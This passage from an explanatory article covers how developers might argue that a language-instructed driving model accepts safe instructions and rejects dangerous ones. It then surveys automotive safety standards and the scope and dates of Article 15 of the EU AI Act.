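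The researchers propose two reusable arguments, one that must show the car rejects dangerous instructions and another that must show it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Whether an instruction is safe also depends on the scene, since reversing may be safe in an empty car park but deadly with a child behind the car. They therefore extend the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions, and work through nine situations, including intersections, lane changes and reversing.

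Yu and colleagues report no measurements of how often SimLingo makes the right choice. Their work is a useful list of what a developer would have to demonstrate, but it is not evidence that SimLingo is safe. They leave the handling of ambiguous and deliberately deceptive instructions to later work.

### Who requires this evidence

Carmakers need evidence of this kind to meet several standards. The older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when SMIRK's detector rejects a road worker. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including its data and training. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes a safety case its central requirement. These standards are voluntary unless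 a law, regulator or customer requires them, and they largely leave developers to decide how much evidence is enough.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must make the systems resilient to faults and errors, for example with backups, and protect them against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article sets no numerical limits and does not explicitly require a safety case.

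The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its duties start later. Under the original text, Article 15 applies from August 2, 2026 to listed high-risk uses in areas such as policing and employment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current legal text before relying on either set.

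Article 15 covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new rules under those laws. A European carmaker that installed a system like SMIRK would therefore have to satisfy the vehicle rules.

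Article 15 can apply to a general transcription or translation tool if a company sells it as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or for one of the listed high-risk uses. A tool is not high-risk just because someone might rely on it in a hospital. The Act also has exemptions for preparatory work within the listed uses, and its introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example.
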